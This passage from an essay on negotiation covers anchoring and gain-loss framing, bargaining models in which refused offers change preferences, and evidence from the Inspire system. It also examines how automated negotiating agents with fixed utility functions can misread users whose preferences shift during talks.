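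Anchors can also affect trade-offs that don't involve money. Ariely and colleagues had people taste a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink, then asked whether they would rather drink a cup of it or listen to an unpleasant noise. Some were asked about one minute of noise and others about three. The one-minute group was later willing to listen for 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while the three-minute group was willing to listen for 162. So the amount of floor space a tenant would give up for a balcony might be as easy to influence as the price they would pay for either.

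### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have often found a weaker effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the shopping experiment with Californian students, using random numbers from a computer. When students named selling prices for six goods, the correlation between number and price was reliable for only one good, at 0.21. In the original study, all six correlations were reliable and ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. For every good, students with the highest numbers asked for more on average than those with the lowest, which suggests a small effect. But when another group named buying prices, those with the highest numbers offered less than those with the lowest for five of the six goods, though none of these differences was reliable.

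Anchors had no detectable effect on the prices people gave for lottery tickets, which Fudenberg and colleagues attribute to people's greater familiarity with simple risks. A simpler reason may be that people could calculate a price from the odds and the prize. When the researchers sorted the random anchors into five groups, the typical answer for a 50% chance of $100 was $50 in four groups and $40 in the other.

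The choice of anchor may also matter. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a third of the participants thought an anchor based on their social security number was informative. In another experiment, 57% thought the experimenter wanted the number to influence them. A person who takes the number as a hint may change their answer just to be cooperative.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Students who had considered 50 cents asked for 29% more than those who had considered 10 cents, compared with about 50% more in the original study. The 29% difference was not statistically significant (*g* = 0.26, 95% interval −0.19 to 0.71). It also depended on the original study's rule of counting every answer above 100 cents as 101, and without that rule the two groups' averages were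 almost identical.

Before the paper appeared in print, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected that the new experiment was too imprecise to contradict the old one. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to reduce them. The length of the noise also had a smaller effect than in the original experiment, and relative to that smaller effect, the anchor mattered about as much as it had originally. Their objection about precision is convincing, because the Bologna result is consistent with both no effect and a substantial one. Maniadis and colleagues themselves warn against drawing conclusions from one small experiment.

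*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Dan Schley and Evan Weingarten, draws on much more evidence, with 2,601 effects from research on all kinds of judgments. People who saw high anchors gave answers averaging 0.83 standard deviations higher than those of people who saw low ones, and the effect remained large after corrections for publication bias. But it was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had incentives.

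Experiments that use a random number as the anchor and real money as the stakes come closest to isolating a change in valuation, because people have little reason to infer anything from the anchor and some reason to answer carefully. The anchoring effect is least dependable under these conditions. A landlord's first demand, by contrast, contains information about rents and about the landlord. It may therefore influence the tenant's counteroffers mostly by changing the tenant's beliefs, with perhaps a small direct effect on what the flat is worth to the tenant. That direct effect should be larger for features without an obvious price, such as a view, than for the rent.

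### Calling the same payoff a profit or a cost

Negotiators may also respond to whether an outcome is described as a gain or a loss. Max Bazerman, Thomas Magliozzi and Margaret Neale tested this in 1985 in a market where people played buyers and sellers of refrigerators. Buyers and sellers had to agree on delivery, a discount and financing, and each person had a table showing what every option was worth to them. Some tables listed net profits, which could add up to $8,000. Others listed expenses, which people had to subtract from a gross profit of $8,000. An agreement that earned someone $4,000 in net profit under the first kind of table would show $4,000 in expenses under the second, which also left them with $4,000.

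People could make as many deals as they had time for. Those whose tables listed profits made more deals and earned more in total than those whose tables listed expenses. In a study Neale and Bazerman published the same year, which simulated a dispute between a union and management, negotiators who thought in terms of gains also conceded more and did better overall.

The researchers based their explanation on the part of prospect theory that concerns risk: people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. A deal on the table is certain, while holding out for a better one is a gamble. Suppose a seller can have $4,000 now, or can hold out with an even chance of ending up with $3,000 or $5,000. If the value of a gain grows with its square root, accepting is better:

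$$\sqrt{4000}\approx 63.2 \;>\; \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{3000}+\sqrt{5000}\right)\approx 62.7$$

A seller who sees the same outcomes as costs compares −63.2 with −62.7 and holds out, because holding out has the higher value. Loss aversion plays no part in this, since counting losses double changes the values to −126.5 and −125.5, and holding out is still better.

The wording changes how much risk the seller will take to get a better deal, but not how the seller ranks the deals themselves. Between two certain deals, the seller prefers a profit of $5,200 to one of $4,000, and a cost of $2,800 to one of $4,000. This differs from the tenant's case, where the offer of a lift makes the tenant stop preferring the balcony. The experiment also avoids a problem with research on first offers, because the wording of a person's own table gives them no information about the other side.

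The effect on joint value is harder to judge. A buyer and seller who split every issue down the middle each made $4,000. If each got the best terms on the issue they cared about most, delivery for the buyer and financing for the seller, both made $5,200. A negotiator who refuses to split the difference may push the other side to look for such a trade, or may just use up time. In this market, a long negotiation left less time for other deals, so people could earn more in total by settling quickly even if their individual deals were no better. A tenant who needs only one flat wouldn't gain from settling quickly in this way.

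Later experiments weakened the case for advising negotiators to "think in gains". William Bottom and Amy Studt found in 1993 that negotiators who thought in losses tended to get a larger share than opponents who thought in gains. Bottom later pointed out that an agreement can itself be a gamble, for example when a seller accepts a share of uncertain future profits. In that case, someone who takes more risks to avoid a loss should be *more* willing to sign. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that negotiators also adopt their opponent's frame, so a tenant may start to think in losses because the landlord talks about losses.

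The wording of a single proposal can matter too. In eight experiments published in 2015, Roman Trötschel and colleagues compared proposals that offered something with proposals that requested something for the same exchange. For example, a landlord could say "You can have the parking space for 50 a month", which draws attention to the space, or "I want 50 a month for the parking space", which draws attention to the tenant's money. People made smaller concessions in response to requests. That could mean that giving up the 50 felt worse, or that the landlord sounded greedier. The first explanation would be more likely if the difference persisted when tenants knew that a coin toss had decided the wording.

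## Bargaining models in which past offers change what a deal is worth

If an offer can change what the other side will accept, a negotiator who knows this should choose offers differently. Economists have worked out how, usually by changing one assumption about what people want in a standard model of two people dividing a fixed amount. In several of these models the talks take a long time, and in one, very patient players waste half of what they had to share.

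### Why fixed preferences lead to an immediate deal

Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model in 1982. Two players, A and B, have a pie of size 1 to divide, which could stand for the gap between the most a tenant would pay and the least a landlord would accept. One player proposes a division. The other accepts it, or refuses and makes a counteroffer in the next round. The number of rounds is unlimited, but both players are impatient. With a discount factor $\delta$ of 0.9, a share of the pie next round is worth 0.9 times as much as the same share now.

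Suppose B proposes first and wants to keep a share $x$. If A refuses, A becomes the proposer one round later and can expect to keep $x$ in turn, which is worth $\delta x$ now. So B has to offer A that much:

$$1-x=\delta x,\qquad x=\frac{1}{1+\delta}$$

With $\delta=0.9$, B keeps 0.526 and offers A 0.474, which A accepts at once. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that this is the only possible outcome if both players act in their own interest at every point. They add that being more patient is always an advantage. If A's discount factor fell to 0.8 while B's stayed at 0.9, B's share would rise to 0.714.

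Players in Rubinstein's model care only about the share they get and the round in which they get it, so earlier offers don't change what they want. A player can announce that an offer is final, but the other can dismiss this as "mere bombast" unless the first player would really be better off walking away.

### A refused offer as a minimum

Duozhe Li's players sometimes would be better off walking away, at least by their own lights. The economist Li (2007), in *Bargaining with history-dependent preferences*, supposes that a player prefers no deal at all to any deal worth less, after discounting, than an offer the player could have accepted earlier. An offer of $x$ in round $s$ therefore sets a minimum, and the minimum grows as time passes. In round $t$ the player needs at least

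$$m_t=\frac{x}{\delta^{\,t-s}}$$

In an example with the same discount factor of 0.9, B offers A 0.40 in round 0 and A refuses. In round 1, A offers B 0.40 and B refuses. From then on, both minimums grow by about 11% a round.

| Round | A needs | B needs | Total | Room left in the pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.444 | 0.938 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.549 | 0.494 | 1.043 | none |

The pie still covers both players' minimums in round 2 but not in round 3. Both players then get nothing, although an even split would still give each of them half.

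B nevertheless had a good reason to refuse 0.40 in round 1. B makes the proposal in round 2, which is the last chance of a deal. B can offer A the minimum of 0.494, and A will take it, because refusing would leave no deal that both could accept. B then keeps 0.506, which is worth 0.456 in round 1, so A would have had to offer 0.456 to settle in round 1.

B's opening offer of 0.40 was a mistake, because it gave A a minimum without securing a deal. A more generous offer might not have worked either. Suppose B had opened with 0.85. If A refused, A's minimum would be 0.944 in round 1 and 1.049 in round 2, which is more than the whole pie, so round 1 would be the last chance for a deal. B would have no minimum yet, so A could ask for almost the whole pie in round 1. That is worth 0.90 in round 0, so A would refuse 0.85.

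This is why players in Li's model concede so little at a time. A refused offer raises what the other side will need later. Making no offers doesn't help either, because the players are impatient and someone has to give way eventually. A small offer reduces the room left for bargaining, which brings forward the round in which one player does better by settling. If both players have a discount factor of 0.9 and value a share by its size, working backwards from that round gives offers of 0.005, 0.066, 0.088, 0.183, 0.234, 0.380 and 0.478. The players take turns, starting with B, and A accepts the last offer in round 6. B ends up with 0.522, almost exactly the share that Rubinstein's model predicts, but by then the pie is worth only 53% of its original value.

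For two equally patient players, the same calculation puts the deal in the last round $n$ for which

$$\delta^n>\frac{1}{1+\delta}$$

| Discount factor | Offers refused before the deal | Value lost through delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 68 | 50% |

At a discount factor of 0.99 the minimums grow by only 1% a round, so the room for agreement shrinks slowly and the talks take far longer. Each round loses less value, but there are so many more rounds that the total loss doesn't fall. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the right-hand side of the inequality approaches a half, and so does the share of the value that survives. This agrees with Li's general result that infinitely patient players lose half. Li also shows that their division approaches the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains and is an even split here.

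### How strict the minimum has to be

Under Li's rule, a player who has just refused 0.40 would rather have nothing than 0.39. People sometimes turn down money out of anger or pride, but the students in Gimpel's first experiment were not this strict about the lift. An earlier version of the paper, *Bargaining with History Dependent Preferences* (2004), relaxes the rule and gives a condition on how heavily players must devalue a worse deal for them to still concede slowly.

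Ordinary loss aversion may not be enough to make a player prefer no deal to one slightly worse than an offer they refused. Keskin's survey *Reference Dependence in Bargaining Models* (2022) describes a model by Driesen, Perea and Peters in which the highest offer a player has refused becomes a reference point $r$. A player who gets less than that values a share $x$ at $x-\lambda(r-x)$, where $\lambda$ measures loss aversion. With $r=0.40$ and $\lambda=1$, a share of 0.39 is worth 0.38, which is still much better than nothing. In the equilibrium Driesen, Perea and Peters found, the players agree immediately, so nobody's reference point ever moves. The possibility that it would move still affects the division, and a more loss-averse player gets less.

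People may also forget past offers. In *Bargaining, reference points, and limited influence* (2020), Kara, Karagözoğlu and Özcan-Tok let an offer influence the reference point for only a limited number of rounds. They found one equilibrium with an immediate deal and another with a delayed one. The delay can occur only if players start the talks with some reference point above zero, as a tenant might after hearing what a friend pays.

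A player might respond to a generous offer by asking for less, out of gratitude. *History-dependent Reciprocity in Alternating Offer Bargaining* (2010) reverses the link between past offers and aspirations in this way, and players again agree immediately. If they are very patient, the responder's share equals the proposer's share divided by the responder's, so the responder gets about 0.618 of the pie and the proposer 0.382. Going first is then a disadvantage. Predicting whether talks will be slow therefore requires knowing whether an offer makes people greedier or kinder, and the evidence on reference points and reactive devaluation doesn't settle this.

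### Reference points that offers move

Jehiel and Compte (2007), in *Bargaining with Reference Dependent Preferences*, a working paper that had circulated since 2003, let offers change valuations without a sudden refusal to accept less. Their players bargain in phases. After each refusal there is some chance that the talks break down, and then a new phase begins. At that point each player's reference point changes, depending on where it stood before and on the largest offer the player received in the phase that failed. It can move part of the way towards that offer, like the tenant's reference point for the lift. A player with reference point $r$ values a share $x$ at

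$$x-r$$

This formula weighs gains and losses equally, so it has no loss aversion. A given share is still worth less to someone who has heard better offers. Half the pie is worth 0.5 to a player with no reference point and 0.2 to one whose reference point is 0.3.

This makes players cautious. For illustration, suppose two players are dividing a pie of size 1, and after a breakdown they share equally whatever exceeds their two reference points. Both reference points start at 0. A offers B 0.4, the talks break down, and B's reference point moves halfway to the offer, to 0.2. That leaves 0.8 to share, so A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.6. Without the offer, A would have received 0.5, so A loses 0.1 even though B never accepted. If A had offered only 0.1, B's reference point would have moved to 0.05 and A would have lost 0.025.

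Jehiel and Compte found that moving reference points can produce gradual concessions and delay, and that the total loss from delay need not disappear as the loss from each round becomes very small. The number of rounds can grow as fast as the loss per round falls, as it does in Li's model.

Slow concessions alone don't show that either side's preferences have changed. *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) derives them from players with ordinary preferences whose concessions improve the other side's alternative to a deal. Suppose a landlord asks for 1,200, a tenant offers 900, and an arbitrator would split the difference at 1,050 if they failed to agree. If the tenant now offers 1,000, the arbitrator would set 1,100. The tenant would pay 50 more in arbitration and has gotten nothing in return, so smaller steps are safer. *Alternating-offer bargaining with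 endogenous commitment* (Yu, 2020) shows that delay can also result if the rules forbid players to take back what they have offered. Delay can occur in Rubinstein's framework too, if both players lose the same small fixed amount each round instead of a percentage.

The mathematics can't always distinguish changed preferences from other motives either. Keskin points out that Abhinay Muthoo's model of commitment uses the same formula as loss aversion. In that model, a player declares a minimum before the talks and is penalized for accepting less, perhaps by embarrassment. A tenant who won't pay more than 950 because any higher rent would feel like a loss would bargain in the same way as one who had promised a partner not to go above it.

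### When disagreement makes people ask for less

In Li's model, people become more demanding over time. They could also become less demanding. For example, a seller whose house has stood empty for a year may have given up on the original price. *Repeated bargaining with reference-dependent preferences* (Hyndman, 2011) studies players who would rather have no deal than get less than their current reference point, but whose reference point may fall after a disagreement.

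The setting also differs, with a new pie to divide in every period. A randomly chosen player proposes the division, and if the other refuses, both get nothing for that period. This is closer to yearly wage talks than to the sale of a house. If disagreement leaves the reference points unchanged, the players always agree, although the reference points affect how they divide the pie. If disagreement lowers them, a player may deliberately provoke a disagreement.

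Suppose A's reference point is 0.3 and B's is 0.6, and whoever proposes gives the other exactly their reference level. It is A's turn. A can settle for 0.4 now or make an offer that B will refuse. A disagreement would lower A's reference point to 0.2 and B's to 0.4. A would then get 0.6 instead of 0.4 when proposing, and 0.2 instead of 0.3 when B proposes. If each proposes half the time, A gains 0.05 per period on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, these later gains are worth 0.45 today, slightly more than the 0.4 that A gives up. With a discount factor of 0.85, they are worth only about 0.28, so A would do better to settle.

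This doesn't solve the full game, because B may also try to lower A's expectations. Hyndman found an equilibrium in which the players are certain to disagree if either player's reference point is above its threshold. They then permanently lose the agreement they could have reached that year.

Li and Hyndman give nearly opposite advice. In Li's model, it is dangerous to offer too much too early because the other side will never accept less afterward, while in Hyndman's, a failed round can lead to a better deal later. To choose between them, a real landlord would need to know whether the tenant's hopes survive a breakdown in the talks. The experiments on ownership suggest that some attachment to an object outlasts its loss, but they are weak evidence of how people feel about an offer after a year of failed talks.

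### Distorted valuations that pay

All these economists assume that people's valuations respond to bargaining. Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, argue that this happens because a distorted valuation can make someone a tougher bargainer, and so leave them better off by the standards they hold outside the talks.

A landlord, when calm, would say that any rent above 800 is better than leaving the flat empty. Three kinds of tenant are equally likely to turn up, willing to pay at most 850, 1,000 or 1,200. In this example, the landlord and tenant settle halfway between the landlord's minimum and the tenant's maximum. During the talks, the landlord may come to feel that the flat is worth more than 800.

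| Minimum the landlord feels | Rent from the 850 tenant | Rent from the 1,000 tenant | Rent from the 1,200 tenant | Average gain over 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 825 | 900 | 1,000 | 108 |
| 1,000 | no deal | 1,000 | 1,100 | 167 |
| 1,200 | no deal | no deal | 1,200 | 133 |

The landlord who feels a minimum of 1,000 loses one tenant in three but earns more on average. A landlord who only pretended to have that minimum would be tempted to give in when the 850 tenant got up to leave, and tenants who guessed this would hold out. A landlord who feels the minimum would let them go. If the distortion is too large, though, the landlord earns less because too many tenants leave.

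Heifetz and colleagues define an equilibrium for feelings as well as for behaviour. Let $u_i$ be person $i$'s utility outside the talks, and let $o(z,\tilde v_j)$ be the outcome if $i$ bargains with a felt valuation $z$ while the other side feels $\tilde v_j$. Person $i$'s distorted valuation $\tilde v_i$ is in equilibrium if it does best by the undistorted standard:

$$\tilde v_i\in\arg\max_{z}\;u_i\big(o(z,\tilde v_j)\big)$$

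Nobody makes this calculation. The idea is that people with profitable dispositions prosper and others copy them, so such dispositions become common. Heifetz and colleagues apply it to a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, and suggest that the endowment effect and self-serving judgments may be distortions that spread this way. If both sides become tougher, some deals that would have benefited both will fail. The tenant with a limit of 1,000 might come to feel that the flat is worth only 950 while the landlord feels it is worth 1,000. They would then fail to agree, although a rent of 900 would have left each of them 100 better off.

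Policies can backfire for the same reason. Economists have long suggested subsidising completed trades when private information prevents people from agreeing. Heifetz and colleagues find that a subsidy can make the distortions worse, so a government that wants to maximise people's gains, measured by their undistorted valuations, may need a larger subsidy than the usual analysis recommends. Sharing ownership of an asset, or defining it less clearly, can make both sides bargain less aggressively. Heifetz and colleagues also distinguish wealth, meaning people's gains by their valuations outside the talks, from happiness, meaning the gains they perceive while bargaining, and the best policy for one is often not the best for the other.

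The theory's weak point is its selection process. A letting agent who negotiates every week might learn to overvalue every flat, or be replaced by someone who does. A tenant who moves every five years has little chance to learn this, and may just have inherited a general stubbornness that is useful elsewhere. The theory also doesn't address the order of offers. It explains why a landlord might overvalue a flat throughout the talks, but not why a tenant would start to prefer a lift after being offered one.

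A reference point can also help a negotiator look successful. *Aspiration and Bargaining*, which Khan and a co-author last updated in May 2026, is about leaders who bargain before an audience that judges them against publicly stated aspirations. When the aspirations are fixed in advance, both leaders can meet them only if those aspirations are moderate and add up to exactly the whole pie. When the leaders choose their own aspirations and don't randomise, at least one aims low. A low target is easy to beat in public, but a leader who cares enough about looking successful may leave constituents with a worse deal.

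### Two flats and no deal

In the models of Li and of Jehiel and Compte, players bargain about one thing and always want more of it, so the models don't cover the tenant's switch from the balcony to the lift. Gimpel notes that the models' results don't extend in any simple way to bargaining over several issues.

The difference can be large. Suppose the tenant turns down the lift flat at 60 points and then the balcony flat at 62. Impatience aside, if Li's rule applies to whole packages, the tenant now needs at least 62 points, and the balcony flat still qualifies. If the rule applies to each issue separately, the tenant needs a lift *and* a balcony. The landlord may have no such flat, in which case two reasonable offers have removed every possible deal. Negotiators often learn what the other side wants by trying out different packages. Gimpel argues that issue-by-issue reference points could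 make this too risky, because any offer might destroy an agreement that was possible before.

Li's model also leaves out private information. Both players know everything about the game, including the minimums that past offers have created, whereas a real landlord can't see the tenant's reference point and has to guess it from refusals, which may be bluffs. Offers can also make a term less valuable by revealing something about it, as with the rent freeze, but in Li's model an offer can only make its recipient more demanding. Heifetz and colleagues include private information but leave out the history of offers. We would need a model with both to tell whether a refused offer helps or hurts the person who made it.

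These models also assume that the players have a lot of foresight. Hyndman describes the players as otherwise perfectly rational, which means they can predict many rounds ahead how each offer will change both sides. A tenant who doesn't notice the attachment that Gimpel describes can't plan around it, and a landlord who doesn't notice it either will make generous offers that Li's players would avoid.

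### What experiments have tested

According to Keskin, nobody had yet tested the rules by which reference points move in these models. The nearest evidence concerns reference points that people already have when bargaining starts. Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, had 264 students in Oslo bargain by alternating offers over a pie that shrank by 10% each round. In one part of the experiment, the pie was the sum of the two players' contributions, which were 20 or 60 units each. Some students received their contribution at random, and others earned it by performing well in a ten-minute coding task.

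If an earned contribution serves as a reference point, a player who contributed more should get more. The results fit this prediction when the proposer had put in 60 and the responder 20. The responder's average share was 41% if the contributions were set at random and 34% if the players had earned them, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.07). When the responder had put in the larger amount, earning it didn't help. The responder got 45%, compared with 48% when contributions were random, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Brekke and colleagues suggest that people may apply whichever idea of fairness suits them, and that nervous responders then give in to the proposer's idea.

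The experiment also bears on Li's model, because a pie that shrinks by 10% a round corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9. At that discount factor, players would settle on the seventh offer under Li's strict rule and on the first under Rubinstein's model. The students' games ended after 1.6 rounds on average with random contributions and 1.9 with earned ones, later than Rubinstein's model predicts but much earlier than Li's. Some games ended early because a responder walked away with nothing, but this happened in only 6% and 9% of games, too few to hide a general tendency to hold out for seven rounds. The students may have had no strict minimums, or they may not have reasoned far enough ahead to see the danger in an early offer.

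Experimental evidence supports the part of Rubinstein's model that concerns patience. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) let people exchange offers quickly but postponed the payment by a week or a month for every round of disagreement. They found that patience is a significant source of bargaining power. This supports the idea that people weigh a deal now against a deal later, but we can't tell from it whether they also weigh a deal against the offers they have refused.

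A direct test would be fairly easy to run. The experimenter could draw a few early offers at random, let people respond to them, and then give everyone the same take-it-or-leave-it offer. If participants watched the draws, they would have no reason to infer anything from the early offers, and with no further rounds they would have no reason to hold out for more. Li's rule implies that those who had turned down a better offer earlier would refuse the final offer and get nothing.

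## What goes wrong when an agent fixes the user's utility in advance

A software agent that bargains for someone usually gets a utility function before the talks and keeps it to the end. If offers change what people want, the agent can bargain skilfully for preferences that person no longer has.

### The usual design

Researchers have entered negotiating agents in the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition since 2010. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (Renting, Hoos and Jonker, 2020) describes an agent built for a tournament of this kind, and the agent's main parts are typical.

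In a tournament, the scenario specifies what the agent's principal wants, but an agent working for a real tenant would first have to ask how much the rent, the lift and the balcony matter. It then gives every package a score between 0 and 1, for example 0.62 for the flat with a balcony and 0.60 for the one with a lift. The agent doesn't consult the tenant again, so these scores stay correct only if the tenant would give the same answers a week later.

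To choose a bid, the agent weighs its principal's utility against what the other side seems to want. One version of the rule picks the package $\omega$ with the highest value of

$$f(\omega,t)=F(t)\,u(\omega)+\big(1-F(t)\big)\,\hat u_o(\omega),\qquad F(t)=\delta\,(1-t^{1/e})$$

Time $t$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and $\hat u_o$ is the agent's estimate of the opponent's utility. The parameter $\delta$ (not a discount factor here) sets how much the principal's own utility counts at the start, and $e$ sets how fast the agent concedes. If both are 1, $F$ is 0.5 halfway to the deadline. If the agent estimates that the landlord would value either deal at 0.50, the balcony flat scores 0.56 and the lift flat 0.55, so the agent asks for the balcony flat.

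The agent's demands change over time, but the utility function $u(\omega)$ behind them does not. If a tenant who wanted a balcony comes to prefer a lift after the landlord has offered one several times, the agent will still ask for a balcony. The agent's estimate of the landlord's utility, $\hat u_o$, has the same weakness, because it treats the landlord's early and late bids as evidence of the same preferences.

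The agent accepts an offer if it is about as good as the bid it would make next, and it becomes less demanding near the deadline. Suppose its next bid is the balcony flat, which it scores at 0.62, and its settings require an offer to score at least as high. It will then turn down the lift flat, which it scores at 0.60, even if the tenant would now choose that flat over any other.

The tournament can't reveal this failure, because the organisers score each deal with the function the agent started from. Renting and colleagues tuned their agent on 1,120 combinations of 20 opponents and 56 scenarios, and it then earned 5.1% more than the runner-up. Without their agent, the top two were about 0.01% apart. An agent that noticed the tenant's change of mind and took the lift flat would lose 3% by this measure. Vente and colleagues report that average utility is by far the most common measure of success.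 They also repeat a list of obstacles to wider use of these agents, including preferences that change over time.

### What Inspire users did with their own scores

The best records of how people behave after stating their utilities come from Inspire, the online negotiation system whose data Gimpel cited. In its standard exercise, a bicycle maker buys parts from a supplier. The two sides negotiate the price, delivery time, payment terms and returns policy, and there are 180 possible packages. The instructions state which direction is better for each side on each issue, but people decide for themselves how much each issue matters.

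*Preference Structures of Negotiators and Negotiation Outcomes* (Vetschera, 2006) describes how Inspire estimates a user's utilities. Users rate the importance of the issues, then score the options within each issue. Next they see some complete packages with scores calculated from their answers, and correct any scores that look wrong. Inspire then fits an additive utility function to the corrected scores.

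When a deal is inefficient by the two sides' scores, Inspire suggests up to five improvements. In *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises*, Cray and Kersten (1999) found that 318 of 528 people who had reached an agreement (60.2%) had a deal that was inefficient by the stated utilities. Only 66 of those 318 (20.8%) went on to the stage for improving it.

Gimpel describes the 20.8% as the share who were willing to accept the improvements, but it is the share who agreed to continue bargaining. Of those 66 people, 39.4% still didn't choose an efficient deal. About 40 people did, or 13% of those who could have improved their agreement. The other 252 declined to continue, which is different from comparing two packages and preferring the worse one.

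Two people with fixed preferences can easily miss the best of 180 packages when neither knows the other's scores, so the 60.2% need not mean that anyone's preferences changed. The refusals are harder to explain, because the existing deal was guaranteed and people could lose only time by continuing. But they also had little to gain, since no one would actually receive any bicycle parts.

Some details count against the idea that offers had changed people's preferences. If each offer moves a person further from the utilities they stated, those who had exchanged the most offers should have found the system's suggestions least attractive. But Cray and Kersten found that people who went on to the improvement stage had *sent* more offers than those who stopped. Gimpel's theory concerns offers *received*, whose effect they don't report, but the two numbers normally rise together when people take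 turns. The people who stopped hadn't lost faith in the scores either, since 65% of them called the utility ratings very or extremely useful, compared with 60% of those who continued.

Errors in the scores could also make people refuse what the system reports as an improvement. Suppose a tenant really values a balcony at 12 and a lift at 10 but enters the numbers the wrong way round, and then agrees to take the flat with the balcony. If the landlord would rather let the flat with the lift, the system will report that switching would benefit both of them. The tenant rightly refuses. The record would then show an inefficient agreement and a refused improvement, although the tenant's preferences never changed.

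The additive formula can also score a package too high even if people enter their scores perfectly. A generous returns policy matters much more to a buyer who has to pay on delivery than to one with 60 days to pay, who can withhold the money if the parts turn out to be faulty. The formula gives the policy the same value in both cases, so the system may suggest a package that combines late payment with easy returns and is worth less to the buyer than its score.

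### Refusing a better offer

Gimpel's other evidence is a 2004 working paper by Vetschera, which covered thousands of Inspire negotiations. About 25% of cases were inconsistent with the stated utilities. As Gimpel describes it, a case counted as inconsistent if someone rejected an offer worth more to them than the final deal, or made one worth less.

Both can happen with fixed preferences. A tenant might gamble by refusing the balcony flat at 62 in the hope of a lower rent, then lose it to someone else and settle for the lift flat at 60. Or the tenant might ask for the lift flat, thinking it was the best they could get, and be pleasantly surprised when the landlord offered the balcony flat. By Gimpel's definition, the tenant has been inconsistent in both stories.

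A stricter test would count only people who refuse an offer and immediately ask for something that scores lower. Even then, Gimpel acknowledges that faults in the elicitation method could explain the mismatch. The 25% is best read as an upper limit on how often such evidence could point to changed preferences, and the true figure may be much lower.

The stated scores do carry information, since people in Vetschera's later study of 2,250 negotiations did better on the issues they had said were important. Buyers who put 0.1 more weight on price agreed to a price about 5 cents lower, within a range of $3.47 to $4.37, and those who put 0.1 more weight on delivery got the parts about three days sooner.

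Between 8% and 34% of users, depending on the issue and their role, gave scores that contradicted the instructions. For example, some sellers' scores didn't rise steadily with the price. These users got worse terms on the issues concerned, as they would if they had misread their role and bargained accordingly. Slips in filling in the form shouldn't have affected the bargaining, so random error is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the mismatches.

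But the same study has the clearest sign that some people changed their minds. Users could redo the elicitation during the talks, and 23% of the 5,143 people with recorded utilities did so. About a third of the repeats came within ten minutes, which suggests that people were correcting mistakes. Another 42% came a week or more after the previous attempt, in talks limited to three weeks. These people may have thought more about the case, been persuaded by the other side, or got used to terms they had been offered. Only persuasion and getting used to the terms would be effects of the talks, and persuasion might have changed people's beliefs rather than their preferences.

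Vetschera used each person's latest scores in the analysis, so the link between weights and outcomes doesn't show that the original scores would have served everyone equally well. But 77% of people answered only once, so for them the original scores were the ones that predicted the outcome. A fixed utility function seems to be a useful but imperfect guide, and we can't tell from the Inspire records how much of the imperfection comes from the offers.

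### When a choice teaches the agent the wrong lesson

An agent could learn from its user's choices instead of relying on a single interview. *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty* (2022) describes an agent that learns users' preferences while it negotiates with service providers over access to personal data. Learning helps if the first answers were inaccurate, but it can make matters worse if the agent assumes that every choice reflects the same fixed weights.

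Suppose the tenant's agent starts out 80% sure that the balcony is worth more than the lift. It also assumes that people pick the flat they prefer 80% of the time. The landlord then offers the lift flat repeatedly, and the tenant becomes attached to the lift. When the agent asks which flat to pursue, the tenant says the lift flat. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the lift has always been worth more become

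$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}=1$$

One choice has taken the agent from 80% sure of the balcony to undecided. If it asks twice more and gets the same answer, the odds in favour of the lift rise to 4 to 1 and then 16 to 1, making it 94% sure that the tenant has always preferred lifts. The agent has counted the three answers as separate evidence of a permanent taste, but they all came from the same attachment, so asking again only makes it more confident.

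The attachment may fade once the landlord stops offering a lift, but the agent's conclusion stays in its memory. Choosing the balcony twice would only bring the odds back to even.

The agent can also misjudge how much a feature is worth. A tenant who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and has fully adjusted to having a lift will want a rent cut worth 20 points to give it up, although gaining it was worth only 10. The agent records the lift as worth 20. A year later, the tenant lives in a home without a lift and is looking to move again. The agent accepts a 15-point loss from higher rent to get a lift, and calculates a net gain of 5 points. The tenant actually gains 10 points and loses 15, or more if paying extra rent also feels like a loss.

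The answers from students in Gimpel's study show how this could happen. An agent that took the rent cuts they requested as fixed tastes would have concluded that students who had seen a lift in every offer cared more than twice as much about lifts as those who had never seen one, even though the difference between the groups came from the sequence of offers the researcher chose to show them.

An agent could misread distrust and new information as well as attachment. A tenant who distrusts the landlord may turn down the flat with a lift because the landlord suggested it, and the agent may conclude that the tenant doesn't care for lifts. A tenant who hears that a flat's balcony overlooks a motorway may reject it, and the agent may stop looking for flats with balconies. In a record of choices alone, these cases look the same as a change in taste.

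### How a wide search can use up a deal

An agent can offer many packages to find out what the other side wants, but Gimpel worried that each offer may also change what that side wants. In his words, each step of the search "deforms the topology of the space".

Suppose a landlord's agent has three flats at the same rent, one with a lift, one with a balcony and one with a parking space. If a flat with none of these is worth 0 points to the tenant, the three are worth 10, 12 and 8, and staying put is worth 5, so the tenant would rather take any of the three than stay put. But the agent offers them one at a time to find out which the tenant likes best, and the tenant turns each down, hoping for something better.

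We assume that each offer moves the tenant's reference point for that feature a quarter of the way from zero to its full value, and that the reference point doesn't fall back during the afternoon. Losses again count double.

| Flats offered so far | Lift flat | Balcony flat | Parking flat | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Lift | 7.5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Lift, parking | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
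| Lift, parking, balcony | −2.5 | 0 | −5 | 5 |

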